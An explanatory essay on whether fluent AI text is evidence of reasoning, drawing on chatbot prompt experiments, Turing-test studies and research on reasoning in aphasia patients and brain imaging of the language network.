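# What the separation of language and thought in the human brain implies for judging AI capabilities from text

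## What do we infer when we judge an AI by its text?

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text. Today, they usually then train it further on instructions, human feedback and problems with checkable answers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and most people judge what these systems can do by reading what they write.

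Some people lose nearly all language after a stroke and can still reason, and brain imaging shows that the brain's language areas are mostly inactive during reasoning. Neuroscientists call this a dissociation, meaning that one ability is lost or inactive while another still works. People have drawn two conclusions about AI from these findings. One is that fluent text is no evidence of reasoning, and the other is that a system trained on text cannot reason. The first is about what a reader can infer and the second is about what a machine can do, so someone could accept either without the other.

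### A fluent wrong answer

A car owner lives 50 metres from a car wash and asks a chatbot whether to walk or drive there to get the car washed. The owner has to drive, since the car must be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces the replies of two chatbots, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek, which both recommended walking. One reply, in faultless English, began by calling the question "trickier than it sounds", gave three numbered reasons for walking, and made an exception only for people with mobility problems. The paper attributes the error to "salience bias", meaning that the chatbots gave more weight to the distance, which the question states, than to the need to bring the car, which it only implies.

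Whether these systems answer a question about a simple errand correctly can depend on the prompt, so a wrong answer does not show that they cannot reason about it. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put nearly the same question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, twenty times under each of six prompts. The bare question produced no correct answers. Adding details about the car and where it was parked raised the score to 30%. An instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised it to 85%, and all the additions together raised it to 100%. A follow-up on the next version, Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with the instruction alone, but scored between 0 and 30% when the same instruction was part of a larger prompt of the kind used in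 commercial products.

These are small experiments on a single question, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, they show that good English in the original reply did not guarantee good reasoning, and that the wrong answer did not prove the model lacked the ability. A capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, and one reply is evidence only of what it did on one occasion.

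### How a language model learns

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) explains that in pretraining, the first stage of training, the network receives text, mostly from the web, and predicts the next token, which is often a word or part of one. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. This measure doesn't take into account whether the text is true, so a false sentence of a common type can have a lower error than a true but unusual one.

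Training a network to predict text can nevertheless reward more than style. A network that can add will predict the end of a written sum better than one that cannot, so pretraining on text that contains sums creates some pressure to learn arithmetic. How much arithmetic a network learns this way is an empirical question.

Developers then train the network on examples of instructions and good responses, and on human judgments of which responses are better. Since 2024 the leading developers have also relied heavily on another kind of training, which produces what the industry calls reasoning models. The model receives a problem in mathematics or programming, writes out intermediate steps (its written reasoning, or "chain of thought") and gives an answer. A program checks the answer, and training makes the sequences that led to correct answers more probable. This training rewards correct answers,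 and text gets no reward merely for resembling human writing. "It only predicts the next word" is therefore a poor description of what such a model's training rewarded, although the model does produce its output one token at a time.

### Two inferences

The step from "it writes well" to "it reasons well" can be called the inference from fluency. Spelled out, it runs:

1. The system writes grammatical, coherent, natural-sounding text.
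2. Text of that quality comes from good reasoning.
3. So the system reasons well.

The whole argument depends on the second premise, which *AI and its consequences for the written word* traces to an inverted proverb. The Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér wrote that "what is dimly said is dimly thought", and admirers of chatbots turn this into "what is clearly said is clearly thought". The essay notes that this inference is not logically valid, though its conclusion may happen to be true.

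A more careful reader would treat fluency as evidence of good reasoning, not as proof. The strength of that evidence is the probability of fluent text from a system that reasons well, divided by the probability of fluent text from a system that reasons badly. This ratio may be well above one for a human stranger who writes lucidly about a hard subject. For a language model it falls close to one, because pretraining directly promotes fluency, whatever else the model learns, and so makes fluent text likely in either case. This argument applies only to how the text is written. A correct solution to a problem that is new to the model can be strong evidence of good reasoning, because a system that reasons badly would seldom produce one.

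The inference from dissociation goes the other way:

1. In the human brain, language and reasoning depend on separate systems, and the language system does not reason.
2. A language model learns from text, and so acquires only what the human language system provides.
3. So a language model cannot reason.

The weak point in the second premise is the inference marked by "and so". The training text includes sums, proofs, plans and quarrels, and a network that learns to predict it may learn something besides grammar and word meanings. Anyone who defends the inference has to show that the network does not.

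### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues use separate terms for the two abilities. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. It covers which strings could be words (English could have *blick* but not *bnick*), how word parts combine, which words fit which slots in a sentence, and how words form sentences. Their main example is "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", where *are* has to agree with *dogs* even though *bedroom* is closer.

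Functional linguistic competence is the use of language to get things done in the world, and it draws on abilities that are not specific to language. They examine four:

- Formal reasoning, which includes logic, mathematics and solving new problems. "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" rests on a small piece of reasoning.
- World knowledge, both factual and commonsense, as in "Not all birds can fly."
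- Situation modelling, or keeping track of people, things and events as a text unfolds. "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown" is a failure of it.
- Social reasoning, which recovers what a speaker intends. "Water!" means one thing from a thirsty person in a desert and another from an impatient diner.

Formal competence includes knowing what a word means and what a phrase means given its words, while functional competence includes general knowledge about the things described. A model can have the first kind of competence and still fail at the second. For example, models handle the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but some fail to conclude that the semantics is better when told that the syntax is. The car-wash replies likewise show perfect formal competence but contain a mistake about where the car needs to be.

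Mahowald and colleagues name two fallacies that come from conflating language and thought. The first, "good at language -> good at thought", is to infer from a model's fluency that it can think well. The second, "bad at thought -> bad at language", is to treat a model's reasoning errors as proof that it must be a bad model of human language. The second is the contrapositive of the first, so a critic who rejects one must also reject the other. A model could fail at multiplication and still be informative about grammar. One model trained on roughly as many words as a child hears scored 86% on a test of telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, compared with 89% for people.

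"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" found that models' formal competence in English was near the human level but their functional competence was patchy. That assessment predates models trained to reason. The paper also said that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence, because language carries so much information about the world. It suggested that a system with both kinds of competence would probably need, or at least benefit from, separate internal mechanisms for each. It did not conclude that language models can't think because language and thought are separate in the brain, although readers sometimes credit it with that inference.

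### The Turing test

People treated text as evidence of a mind long before language models existed. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In Turing's examples, the interrogator requests a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the respondent answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Whether or not Turing intended the error, it suits a contestant trying to seem human. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

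The game requires more than fluency, because the interrogator chooses the topics and can follow up. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, recalls that Turing compared it to an oral examination, which reveals whether a candidate understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". Rapaport also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. A person who accepts the AI summary above a list of search results is having a friendly conversation, and is judging the AI credulously without having chosen to judge it. People are most tempted to infer understanding from fluency in this kind of conversation.

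The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no number of sensible answers to probing questions could guarantee intelligence. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. Imagine that programmers list every one in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by writing down what a particular person would say, and store the list in a machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further remark, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. The machine can answer anything sensibly for an hour, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on the process that produces it.

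Block considered the objection that nobody could build a machine that looks up its replies in a list of conversations. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour holds a hundred of them, the list has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the argument needs only a logically possible machine. That reply is fair against his target, a definition of intelligence as conversational ability, but it matters much less for someone weighing evidence about an actual system. No language model can hold such a list, so one that converses well on unforeseen topics must be doing something more general than looking up whole conversations. This leaves open whether it is reasoning, and Block allowed that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems would have an intelligence of its own. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects the argument altogether.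 In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, he argues that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings.

Language models have passed a standard version of the Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. They analysed 1,023 games with 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants. Some models received a persona prompt, an instruction to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

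| System | Share of games in which interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

In a repeat with fifteen-minute games, GPT-5 with the persona reached 59% and ELIZA 17%.

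The table is odd as evidence about reasoning. GPT-4.5 was the same network in both conditions, yet its score doubled with a change of persona. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which works by spotting keywords and returning stock phrases. The interrogators' habits explain much of this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and they most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdicts. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude to be AI. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of the test that "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness".

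Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) call claims of a pass premature and suspect that short time limits explain them. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, they removed the time limit, included the man-and-woman game as the benchmark, and ran 37 games of each type. Only one participant mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. This result shows that an unhurried interrogator can identify that model, but GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that passed, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest.

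### How wording changes a reader's trust

In ordinary use, people judge whether an AI's answer is right, rather than whether the writer is human, as in a Turing test. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how people judge correctness. In the study, 301 participants each saw 40 answers from a model, along with the questions and the model's explanations, and rated how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

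The main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants who read the default explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. These participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

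Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations, using three lengths and three degrees of professed certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and the degree of certainty. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

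The experiment varied length and stated certainty but not grammar, so it tests an inference closely related to the one from fluency. Most participants were not experts, and they accepted the model's answer in 82% of multiple-choice responses. They had little besides the wording to judge by, as people usually do when they ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject. Text that a model didn't write can also persuade people. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with supporting material had average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they judged wrongly, and retrieved passages produced more confidence than a model's explanations did.

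Readers' sensitivity to wording can also help them. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, participants became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, probably because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

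## Can people reason after losing language?

The inference from dissociation starts with the claim that language and reasoning depend on separate systems in the human brain. One way to test this claim is to give problems to adults who have lost language. If people reason in words and sentences, these adults should fail to solve them.

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, most often a stroke in the left hemisphere, and its severity varies widely. If someone with mild aphasia solves a puzzle, that is weak evidence that people can reason without language, because they may have used the language they still have. Researchers therefore look for people with as little language left as possible, and must measure how much remains.

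### What severe aphasia takes away

"The diver splashed the dolphin" is a reversible sentence, meaning that it still makes sense if the two nouns swap places, but describes a different event. A person who understands the separate words but not the grammar knows that there was a diver, a dolphin and some splashing, but not who splashed whom. The same person can understand "The diver opened the tin" from the words alone, because only the diver could have done the opening.

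In the usual test, a researcher presents a reversible sentence and two pictures, one with the roles swapped, and the person points to the picture that fits. Guessing gives a score of about 50%. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues gave three men with severe aphasia, S.A., S.O. and P.R., 100 spoken and 100 written items of this kind. Half the sentences were passive, so the men could not do well by assuming that the first noun always named the doer.

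S.O. and P.R. had suffered strokes. S.A. had an infection beneath the membrane lining the skull, which damaged the blood vessels supplying the left side of his brain. None of them could build a clause. P.R.'s speech consisted largely of stock phrases such as "I can't" and "every day", and S.O. produced almost no speech or writing. Their scores on some of the language and arithmetic tests were as follows.

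| Test (maximum score) | Chance score | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reversible sentences (100) | 50 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written reversible sentences (100) | 50 | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Judging whether a written sentence is grammatical (40) | 20 | 26 | 35 | 21 |
| Matching a spoken word to a picture (66) | 16.5 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Naming pictures aloud (60) | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtraction with the larger number first or second (40) | – | 40 | 35 | 37 |
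| Division with the larger number first or second (40) | – | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Expressions with brackets (64) | – | 45 | 52 | 43 |
| Adding and subtracting fractions (30) | – | 27 | 27 | 20 |
| Whole-number multiplication (20) | – | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Whole-number division (20) | – | 19 | 11 | 16 |

Poor short-term memory doesn't explain the failures on reversible sentences, because all three men could hold enough items in mind for sentences of that length. But their language losses were uneven, since S.O. could often tell whether a written sentence was grammatical and all three still understood most single words.

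### Arithmetic without grammar

Arithmetic has something like a grammar. The expressions 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 differ only in order, much like the two sentences about the diver and the dolphin. Brackets work like embedded clauses. 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. If people translate such expressions into language to work out their structure, the men should have failed at these problems too.

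S.A. correctly solved all 40 subtraction problems in which order mattered. On the bracket problems, the three men together made 52 errors in 192 attempts, and only seven came from working left to right. The rest were presumably slips of calculation. Varley and colleagues also asked them to write a number between two whole numbers, then keep writing bigger ones that were still below the upper limit. S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, changed the last digit to get 2.997 and 2.999, and then went back to adding decimal places. A person who does this has grasped a rule that can be applied to its own output indefinitely, a property that linguists regard as central to grammar.

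The men were not calculating in number words either. S.O. wrote the correct word for a quantity of counters only 14% of the time, but he wrote the correct numeral every time. P.R. could name a quantity only by counting up to it from one, so he could not name zero.

"Intact" is too strong a word for some of these results. Varley and colleagues reported scores out of the maximum, with no control group. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced mathematical training, so his 11 out of 20 on division suggests that he had lost some ability, mainly with two-digit divisors. The three men show that arithmetic can survive the loss of grammar, but they are unusual, because the two are often impaired together. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (Duricy, Durisko and Fiez, 2025) notes that about 30% of stroke survivors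 have trouble with numbers, and that earlier studies consistently found the worst trouble in people with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding.

### Causes and other people's beliefs

Varley and Siegal (2000) had already tested S.A., a retired police officer, on problems that people don't learn at school, which helps answer the objection that arithmetic is a special case because it is a drilled skill with its own notation. Adams (2020) describes the experiments in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*. In one, S.A. saw a picture of an event, such as a car that had hit a tree, and pointed to the most likely cause from three other pictures: an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. He also scored at the 84th percentile on Picture Arrangement, a part of the Wechsler intelligence test in which people arrange drawings into a story.

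Other tasks required him to track what someone else believed. S.A. looked into a pillbox, found buttons, and had to indicate what another person would think was inside. The correct answer is pills, but people who can't separate their own knowledge from someone else's tend to answer buttons. S.A. made some mistakes but scored well above chance. A second man with severe aphasia, M.R., got five out of five on similar tasks and scored at the 64th percentile on the causal tests.

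The experimenters used a bag of balls to teach S.A. what he was being asked. He guessed how many balls it held while they showed him a card with a thought bubble and the word "think", then counted them while they showed him a card with the word "really". Adams asked Varley how the patients understood the questions, and Varley answered that they did come to understand them, but only with much help from gestures and drawings. Adams still worries that this understanding might have taken a linguistic form. He also suggests that the patients may have had more linguistic competence than tests with reversible sentences showed, just as people with dyslexia see perfectly well although they misread words.

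This worry is stronger for the belief tasks, where the question depends on a pair of words, than for Picture Arrangement, where a person can see what to do from one example. Adams also describes an experiment that tested communication without words. A sender knew where two tokens should end up on a three-by-three grid and had to convey the other player's target by moving one token. A man with global aphasia succeeded in 80% of rounds as the sender and 79% as the receiver.

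### Hidden rules and missing patterns

The strongest patient evidence so far concerns logical reasoning. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested S.A. again, at age 78 and 33 years after his injury, along with G.S., a 50-year-old man who had had a stroke two years earlier. Both men scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar, including reversible sentences.

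In the main task, the participant had to discover a hidden rule. They saw one list of numbers turn into another, for example [1 2 3] into [3 2 1], and then had to write what a new list such as [8 6] would become. The rule in this example is to reverse the list. Other rules were to add two to every number, delete repeats, or move the first three numbers to the end. Each rule had up to 14 problems, and the experimenters stopped once the participant answered four in a row correctly. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40. G.S. also drew diagrams of some of his rules, including one that inserted each number's position in the list after the number.

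The other task was matrix reasoning from a standard intelligence test, in which the participant chooses which of five options completes an array of shapes. S.A. scored 25 out of 30 and G.S. scored 26. By the test's age-adjusted norms, S.A. was 2.3 standard deviations above average, better than roughly 99% of people his age, and G.S. was 1.8 above, better than roughly 96%.

Forty healthy people of similar age also took the hidden-rule test. Each did ten rules in one session. Because of their health, S.A. did about four per session and G.S. about six. The shorter sessions left the patients fresher, which may have helped them a little.

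### Comparing one patient with a few controls

A z-score can be used to judge whether a patient's score, such as 19 out of 25, is normal. It is the patient's score minus the controls' average, divided by the controls' standard deviation. This calculation treats the controls' average and spread as exact values for healthy people in general, when they are only estimates from a sample. *A taste for words and sounds*, a study of one person who experiences tastes on hearing words, explains that with fewer than 50 controls, z-scores therefore make the individual look more abnormal than the evidence warrants.

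Crawford and Howell (1998) proposed a modified t-test to correct this, and researchers now use it widely for rare conditions. Ferreira-Correia, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations*, for instance, apply it to a disease resembling Huntington's. The formula is

t = (x − m) / (s × √((n + 1) / n))

where *x* is the patient's score, *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the controls, and *n* is the number of controls. The square root is there because two things vary. One healthy person's score varies around the true mean with a variance of about s², and the mean of *n* controls varies around it with a variance of about s²/n. Together these make s² × (n + 1)/n. The researcher then looks up the result in the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has thicker tails than the normal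 curve and so allows for the uncertainty in *s*.

In an invented example, ten healthy people solve 16 of 20 puzzles on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and a patient solves 12. The z-score is (12 − 16)/2 = −2, for a two-tailed p-value of about 0.046, so the patient counts as impaired by the usual 5% standard. The Crawford-Howell test gives t = −4/(2 × √1.1) = −1.91. With nine degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.09, so the researcher can't conclude that the patient is impaired.

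This caution is useful for showing a deficit but less reassuring for showing that there isn't one. With ten controls, a patient has to score about 2.4 standard deviations below the mean to count as impaired on the test, and with forty controls about 2.05. A patient could lose a good deal of ability and still "not differ significantly" from healthy people.

Both men's scores here are better than that phrase suggests. Kean and colleagues report p-values above 0.499 for both on the hidden rules. If the tests were two-tailed, both men scored within about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the control average, which rules out a large deficit relative to other people. Either man could still have declined from a high starting point, since nobody had given S.A. or G.S. these tests before their injuries.

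### Patients who cannot reason

Larger studies, however, have found that people with aphasia can struggle with tasks that require no speech. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* (Gainotti, 2021) reviews a long series of experiments by the neurologist Ennio De Renzi and colleagues, in which people with aphasia did badly on visual puzzles, on sorting objects by an abstract property and on matching objects to their typical colours and sounds.

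Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) provide the most direct challenge in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*. They compared 37 people with aphasia to 23 people who had had left-hemisphere strokes but scored in the normal range for language. On Picture Arrangement, the kind of test on which S.A. had reached the 84th percentile, the people with aphasia earned 35% of the available points and the others earned 61%. The groups scored about equally at matching faces, which requires looking but little reasoning.

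A second experiment, with 81 patients, used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The patient sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which one counts, and learns only whether each choice was correct. After a run of trials, the examiner changes the rule without warning. People with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six categories, compared with 4.4 for people without it. How well the patients understood speech predicted their scores (a correlation of 0.46), but how fluently they spoke did not.

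The worst results came from seven people who had lost most of their comprehension. Five had Wernicke's aphasia, in which people may speak easily but make little sense, and two had a related condition in which they could still repeat what they heard. Six of the seven completed one category and got no further, so they had evidently understood what to do. They may have been unable to work out a new rule, as Baldo and colleagues think, or unable to let go of the old one, which is a different ability.

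Picture Arrangement is also weaker evidence than the averages suggest. Baldo and colleagues used Picture Completion, in which people spot what is missing from a drawing, as a comparison task that needs less reasoning. The gap between the groups was smaller on that task, 49% against 69%, and not statistically significant after adjustments. But measured against the general population, more people with aphasia were severely impaired on Picture Completion (seven of 37) than on Picture Arrangement (five of 37). If losing language specifically harmed reasoning, one would expect the reverse.

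### Did the famous patients keep enough language?

Baldo and colleagues argue that S.A. and others like him succeed because they lost grammar but kept "core language", the ability to understand and produce meaningful words and phrases. By their standard, a person has severe aphasia only if they also fail to match single words to pictures. Someone who can still match them may have enough inner speech left to talk themselves through a problem.

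The 2005 scores support the factual part of this. S.A. matched 60 of 66 spoken words to the right pictures, compared with the 16 or 17 expected from guessing. Baldo and colleagues also found that people who had lost mainly grammar often did well on the team's reasoning tests. The two research groups therefore agree that an adult can reason without grammar but disagree about whether word meanings are necessary.

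S.A. probably could not have solved the hidden rules with his remaining words alone. In 2005 he could name none of 60 pictures aloud and could write the names of only 24. To put "move the first three numbers to the end" into inner speech, he would have needed a way to say what moves and where it goes, and he failed to work out this kind of relation in reversible sentences. According to the news article *Separating logic and language* (2026) from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the two men used gestures or sketches to convey the rules they had found. Single words may still have helped as labels for keeping a number or a shape in mind, and the tests don't rule that out.

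A few older cases come closer to the patients Baldo and colleagues ask for. Adams recounts a 1973 experiment by Glass, Gazzaniga and Premack with seven people who had global aphasia. They recognised only some short common words, and matched words to pictures correctly 54 to 59% of the time. They still sorted pictures correctly into animals and plants, or edible and inedible plants. After about a month of training, most of them could use paper shapes as symbols for "same", "different" and "not". These people still had concepts, and could learn to combine symbols for them. But sorting pictures is a much simpler task than finding a hidden rule, so the experiment answers only part of the objection.

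### Do strokes damage neighbouring areas together?

Kean and colleagues argue that anatomy could explain the results of the group studies. A stroke cuts off blood to all the tissue a vessel supplies, which may serve several functions. If areas for language and reasoning lie close together, a large stroke will often damage both, and patients with worse language will tend to reason worse even though neither ability depends on the other. That closeness can't explain a patient who loses one ability and keeps the other, so neuropsychologists give more weight to a dissociation than to a correlation.

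Baldo and colleagues anticipated part of this and adjusted their comparisons for the size of the damage, but two strokes of equal volume can destroy different parts of the brain. In the Picture Arrangement study, the adjustment also had to correct for a large difference, since the damage averaged 136 cubic centimetres in people with aphasia and 32 in the others. With so little overlap between the groups, the result depends on the assumption that scores fall steadily as damage grows. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that separate but overlapping networks might explain their findings.

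The anatomical reply is less complete in its details. Baldo and colleagues had earlier mapped which injuries went with failure on visual puzzles. Failure on puzzles that required relational reasoning was linked to damage at the back of the left temporal lobe, in a region important for understanding language. Failure on puzzles that required only continuing a visual pattern was linked to damage in a different region, nearer the visual areas. For the reply to explain these findings, some tissue needed for reasoning must lie close enough to the temporal region for the same strokes to damage both. That may be so, but Kean and colleagues argue from proximity in general and don't identify the tissue.

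Neither group tests whether a stroke can damage word meanings and knowledge together. Gainotti and colleagues proposed that in aphasia, trouble with non-verbal tasks is linked much more to the loss of word meanings than to the loss of speech sounds. A stroke that destroys the meaning of the word "kettle", for example, may also damage what the person knows about kettles. Such a patient would fail to understand the word and would struggle to put pictures of someone making tea in order, even if they had never used language to reason. Patients with Wernicke's aphasia would then be weak evidence for either side, because a test could not separate their lost words from their lost knowledge.

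Baldo and colleagues also cite experiments in which healthy people solve problems less well while repeating nonsense syllables aloud, but are disturbed much less by tapping a rhythm. Kean and colleagues object that many such experiments don't check that the two distractions are equally difficult. Repeating syllables also occupies brain areas that control speech movements, which are separate from the areas that handle words and grammar. Baldo and colleagues claim only that language supports complex reasoning, and they say explicitly that it may not be indispensable. This claim is consistent with all of S.A.'s scores.

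### Few patients, all of whom once had language

The cases are few because severe loss of language with so much else preserved is rare. Counting papers overstates the number of cases, since S.A. took part in the studies of 2000, 2005 and 2026. He and P.R. also appear in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, a study of how people understand pictured events.

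Adams compares the patients to white ravens, because a single white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black. If S.A. can find hidden rules without grammar, then grammar isn't necessary for an adult to find them, even if other patients fail. But a handful of selected patients can't show how often reasoning survives the loss of language, or whether most healthy people rely on language when they reason. S.A. also had three decades to find other ways of doing things, although Adams reports that brain scans of patients in this line of research showed no large-scale reorganisation during calculation.

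Kean and colleagues also did not show that a person without grammar can carry out a purely deductive argument. They tested deduction in healthy adults with syllogisms, but could not give these to S.A. and G.S. because syllogisms are made of sentences. They gave S.A. and G.S. matrix puzzles instead, which mix deduction with guessing at a pattern.

All of these patients grew up with language. S.A. lost his at 45, after schooling and a career in English. Varley and colleagues accept that number words and grammar may help children acquire mathematics, even if adults can later calculate without them. Baldo and colleagues describe a deaf woman, "Chelsea", who was not exposed to language until she was 32. She completed visual patterns without error but solved only 20% of the puzzles that required relational reasoning. She had also missed all formal schooling, so we can't tell from her scores whether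 she had needed schooling or earlier exposure to language.

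## Does the brain use its language areas to reason?

S.A. and G.S. worked out hidden rules after losing their grammar, but people with healthy brains might still use their language areas whenever they reason. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can test this by measuring changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in brain activity by a few seconds. The scanner records a signal from thousands of blocks of tissue called voxels, each a few millimetres across, and researchers compare the signal between tasks. If people reason in words and sentences, the areas that respond to sentences should also respond to sums, logic puzzles and computer programs.

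### How a localizer works

Language areas sit in slightly different places in different people, so researchers first find them in each participant with a short test called a localizer. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, the study of pictured events in which S.A. and P.R. took part, used this procedure with healthy participants:

1. Participants read twelve-word sentences and lists of twelve pronounceable nonwords, such as "bizby" and "acworrily". The items appear one at a time, for just under half a second each. The test takes about twelve minutes.
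2. For every voxel, the researchers calculate how reliably it responds more to sentences than to nonwords. Readers have to recognise letters and sound them out in both cases, so the difference mostly reflects word meanings and grammar.
3. The researchers mark out six regions of the left hemisphere where 220 earlier participants tended to show this difference. In each region, they select the 10% of the participant's voxels that show it most clearly.
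4. The participant does another task, in a critical version and a control version. The researchers average the signal over the selected voxels and compare the two versions.

The selected voxels make up that person's language network. Researchers usually report the strength of a response as a percentage change in the scanner's signal. They measure the response to sentences using different scans from those used to select the voxels, because voxels selected partly by chance would otherwise look more responsive than they are.

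This procedure can select a voxel that responds to both sentences and sums, so it doesn't rule out finding that the network responds to reasoning. But some versions of the localizer can miss voxels that handle both language and mental effort. In those versions, participants also have to remember what they read, which is harder with nonwords. Such a voxel might then respond about equally to sentences and nonwords, and the researchers would not select it. The version above has no memory test. Kean and colleagues also note that researchers can find the same network without comparing sentences and nonwords, by looking for areas whose activity rises and falls together.

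### Why group averages were misleading

Older studies usually fitted every participant's brain to a standard template and averaged the signal at each point across people. A point on the template might fall inside the language area in half the participants and inside a neighbouring area that responds to any difficult task in the other half. The average at that point would then show a response to both sentences and sums, even if no participant has tissue there that responds to both.

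Something similar happened with Broca's area, the part of the left frontal lobe that Paul Broca identified as the seat of speech in 1861. Later researchers disagreed about whether it was specialised for language or served many kinds of thinking. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area*, examined 40 people individually and found both kinds of tissue in the area. The table shows how much the signal rose, in percent, from the easy to the hard version of some of their tasks. An asterisk marks a statistically significant rise.

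| Task | Language tissue, front part | Language tissue, rear part | General tissue, front part | General tissue, rear part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding larger numbers | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49* | 0.22* |
| Remembering more locations | −0.33 | −0.15 | 0.46* | 0.27* |
| Remembering more digits | −0.04 | 0.28* | 0.11 | 0.32* |
| Stroop task (ignoring a misleading word) | 0.08 | 0.28* | 0.40* | 0.33* |

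Harder sums did not change the signal in the language areas. Remembering more digits, however, raised it by 0.28 in the rear part of those areas, nearly as much as the 0.32 difference by which sentences exceeded nonwords there. Fedorenko (2014), in *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension*, suggests that this kind of overlap may come from smoothing the images, which spreads signal between neighbouring areas. Participants may also have silently repeated the digits.

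Fedorenko also summarises a 2011 study of the whole language network that she carried out with Behr and Kanwisher. The network's regions did not respond to arithmetic, working memory or tests like the Stroop task, except for one region in the left middle frontal gyrus. The 2011 and 2012 papers share some data, so they are not independent confirmations.

The general-purpose tissue belongs to the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that respond to many kinds of difficult task. Researchers can also find this network with a localizer, usually by comparing brain activity during hard and easy tests of memory for locations on a grid. Damage to the network is associated with lower fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

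### Computer code

Computer code is more like ordinary language than arithmetic is, because it has words and a grammar, and people write it partly for other people to read. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) scanned 24 adults reading short programs in Python, a text-based language, and another 19 reading programs in ScratchJr, which uses picture blocks and was designed for young children. All the participants knew the programming language they were tested on. They had to predict what each program would do, and they also solved problems with matching content in ordinary English.

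The multiple demand network responded more to code than to the English problems, by 1.03 for Python and 1.38 for ScratchJr. The language network responded more to the English problems than to code, by 0.98 for Python and 0.99 for ScratchJr. Understanding a program therefore seems to depend mainly on areas that also handle other difficult tasks.

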